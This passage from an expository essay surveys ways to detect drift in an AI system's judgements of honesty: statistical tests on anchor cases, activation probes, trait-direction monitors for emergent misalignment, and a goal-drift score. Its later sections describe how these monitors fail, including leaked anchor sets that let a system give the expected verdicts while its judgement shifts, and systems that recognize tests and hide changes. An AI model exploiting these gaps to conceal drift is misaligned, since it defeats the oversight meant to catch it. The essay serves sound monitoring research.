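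A company that finds this too insensitive can test in two stages. It treats a z of 2.6 as a warning and immediately repeats the test on 1,000 reserve cases. An unchanged system would produce a warning about once every two years, and the second test, at the 5% level, would confirm about one in 20 of these, so a false alarm would occur roughly once every 40 years.

The anchor cases need to be distinct, rather than rewordings of a few cases. Kaplan found that correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Tripling the variance here would reduce the z-score from 2.6 to 1.5.

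The sign test also detects only a net change in one direction. If 30 verdicts flipped each way, z would be 0, even though the system might be drawing the boundary quite differently. To detect this, the company can compare the total number of flips with the number between two runs of the baseline. If two baseline runs differ on 40 cases on average, 60 flips are at least 3.2 standard deviations above that average. Adding this test doubles the number of tests to correct for.

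#### Grouping the cases by topic

Suppose the company had sorted the cases into 20 topics of 50 before the first test. One topic, descriptions of flats, contains 16 of the 40 flips to "dishonest" and none of the 20 flips to "honest". If each direction were equally likely, 16 flips would all go the same way about once in 33,000 tests. The other 19 topics have 24 flips to "dishonest" and 20 to "honest", which gives a z of 0.6, so there is no clear sign of change outside descriptions of flats.

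Correcting for multiple tests makes the threshold stricter. Testing 20 topics every week for 52 weeks takes 1,040 tests, which lowers the threshold to a probability of about 1 in 21,000. Sixteen flips in the same direction would meet it, but 15 would not, because their probability is 1 in 16,384, which is above the threshold.

A topic of 50 cases can therefore reveal a change only if almost a third of its verdicts flip. To detect a change in a tenth of the verdicts, each topic would need at least 160 cases, or 3,200 in all. A topic of five cases is too small to reveal any change, because even five flips in the same direction have a probability of 1 in 16, which is too high to pass a single uncorrected test. The company also has to define the topics in advance, because the correction doesn't hold if it draws them around the flipped cases afterwards.

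### Comparing internal representations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. An engineer could train a probe on one version of a model, freeze it, and check whether it still works on the next. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two small models with 12 kinds of update. The probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests when the weights were stored at lower precision, but in 43% after LoRA fine-tuning. Across all updates, the AUC of harmfulness probes fell that much in 36% of tests.

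In most of these failures, the models still represented the distinction, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used. In a sample of tests, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A failing probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept has changed.

Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 tests in which a probe had become unreliable. Like the Procrustes rotation for word vectors, such a map could remove a real change in the concept along with the change of coordinates. Duan did not test for this, but fitting the map on prompts unrelated to the concept should reduce the risk.

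Another approach avoids the map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each case x by its angles to a fixed set of examples a₁ to a_k:

R(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a_k)]

One method measures the angles between vectors that join the activations from all layers. Rotating the whole space leaves the angles unchanged, and models of different sizes produce lists of angles of the same length. When Bakker and Louizos trained probes on these lists from one model and applied them to another, the probes kept an average of at least 85% of their advantage over chance in each group of tasks. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when transferred between two models of the same dimensions.

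The same idea could track a value concept, although Bakker and Louizos did not use it that way. If the angle between the "cosy" advertisement and a set of clear lies falls from 70 to 50 degrees, while other cases stay where they were, the advertisement's representation has probably become more like that of a lie. A failed comparison would be harder to interpret, because a transferred probe can fail to detect a property that is present in the model. For example, a transferred probe for whether a mathematical solution was correct had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

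#### Monitoring trait directions

Other researchers track movement along directions they associate with traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used "persona vectors" to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. It targeted emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

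For honesty, they gave the original model instructions to be honest or dishonest, followed by the same 30 questions. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions, scaled to length 1, is the honesty direction d. At each checkpoint k during training, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts to get h_k and measured the movement since the start:

Δs = (h_k − h₀) · d

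A regression model then predicted the share of misaligned answers from all seven movements, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. On three training datasets not used for calibration, it missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on five of 251 safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues also tested a monitor based on a single persona vector, which missed 4% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 26% of the safe ones. When they replaced the original seven directions with seven for traits such as humour and formality, the seven-direction monitor missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints.

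The researchers also trained models on harmful or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on harmless answers also moved the activations. In Llama, it moved them 72% as far as training on harmful answers did, but the pattern across the seven traits differed enough that the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all the models, the monitor raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the safe checkpoints.

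The calibration often failed to transfer. When training changed all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16% after. Even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable if a model was already misaligned at the start, which is a serious limitation for a system that may have drifted before monitoring began. The monitor also gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised its alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four.

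These experiments validate a detector of misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning, but not a measure of a model's concept of honesty. Nghiem and colleagues caution against treating the seven traits as separate measures, and Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice also changed such readings.

Judging from the formula, Δs also may not show whether the concept itself has changed. The direction d comes from the original model and stays fixed, so Δs measures how far the average activation has moved along the old honesty direction. That average could move even if the model still sorted every case the same way, and the boundary could move without changing the average. To test the concept itself, a researcher would have to extract the direction again from the new version and check how both versions sort the anchor cases.

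### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a single score for systems that repeatedly revise their own work. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's current answers with its first ones:

GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.12 · lexical + 0.21 · structural + 0.29 · distributional

The semantic part of the index is half the cosine distance between embeddings of the first and current answers. The lexical part compares word frequencies, the structural part compares features such as length and lists, and the distributional part compares collections of embeddings. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

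In tests on 189 tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, quality scores rose by 18% on code, 17% on mathematics and 4% on truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. These averages don't show that the index detects harmful drift, and a rule that stops the process when the index reaches 0.44 helps keep them low. Sahoo and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they set the weights and threshold from only 54 observations. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

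The formula suggests that the index is unsuitable for value concepts. Even if two answers have unrelated embeddings, with a cosine of 0, the semantic part adds only 0.38 · 0.5 = 0.19, less than half the threshold. A reply that changes from "this is dishonest" to "this is not dishonest" may hardly change any of the four parts, while a harmless change of format can raise several. On the truthfulness tasks, separate checks against explicit rules recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, while the index averaged 0.35. The index always measures change from the first version, which is worth keeping because small steps can add up.

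### Who supplies the reference

Judging which changes are mistakes requires reference verdicts from people, whose own usage also shifts. A company therefore needs stored verdicts from an earlier panel, to measure how far the system has moved from its starting point, and new verdicts from a current panel, to check whether people would agree with it today. It also has to decide whose usage counts. Tenants and estate agents may disagree about whether "cosy" is an honest description, and no statistical test can settle whose usage should define honesty. The procedures suggested below are untested.

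In the weekly example, a current panel could rejudge only the 60 flipped cases and a random 60 of the other 940, without being told what the system said. If the panel has reversed its verdict on six of the 60 unflipped cases, usage has probably changed on about 94 cases where the system has not. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 45 to 190.

A change of definition is easier to handle when it is made openly. Lamaakal divides stored records into those that a revised rule can't affect, those that a program can relabel, and ambiguous ones that go to a person. A company that rewrites its definition of honesty could divide its anchor set the same way and record which version of the definition each verdict used.

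#### Stale and leaked anchor sets

An anchor set becomes stale when people start to ask about things it doesn't cover, such as cloned voices. Label-free tests can help by comparing live requests with the anchor cases. Bakker and Louizos found some support for this approach, as their probes for unsafe answers transferred less well between collections of prompts when the new prompts lay further from the nearest anchors. The company can then add new cases and run the saved baseline on them too, so the comparison with the past continues.

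Leakage is harder to notice. If the anchor cases get into the training data, the system may learn the expected verdicts and keep giving them while its judgement of similar cases changes. One precaution is to keep a second, sealed set and use it rarely. If 2% of verdicts have changed on 1,000 regular cases but 9% have changed on 1,000 sealed ones, the difference is about seven standard errors, and the regular set is no longer a fair sample. Sending cases to an outside provider may expose them, so a sealed set can lose its value after one use.

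#### Systems that recognize tests

A system that recognizes the anchor cases as a test may answer them differently from real requests. Kaplan cites evidence for and against this. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, and found that adjusting its activations made it behave as it did with real users. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models that mention being tested behave much as they otherwise would.

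Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and also reading internal states, but did not test either defence against deliberate concealment. The guarantees of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor do not cover models that recognize evaluations. A company could make anchor cases harder to recognize by wording them like ordinary requests and mixing them into its normal traffic, but a system that had learned to hide a change could still produce a stable result.
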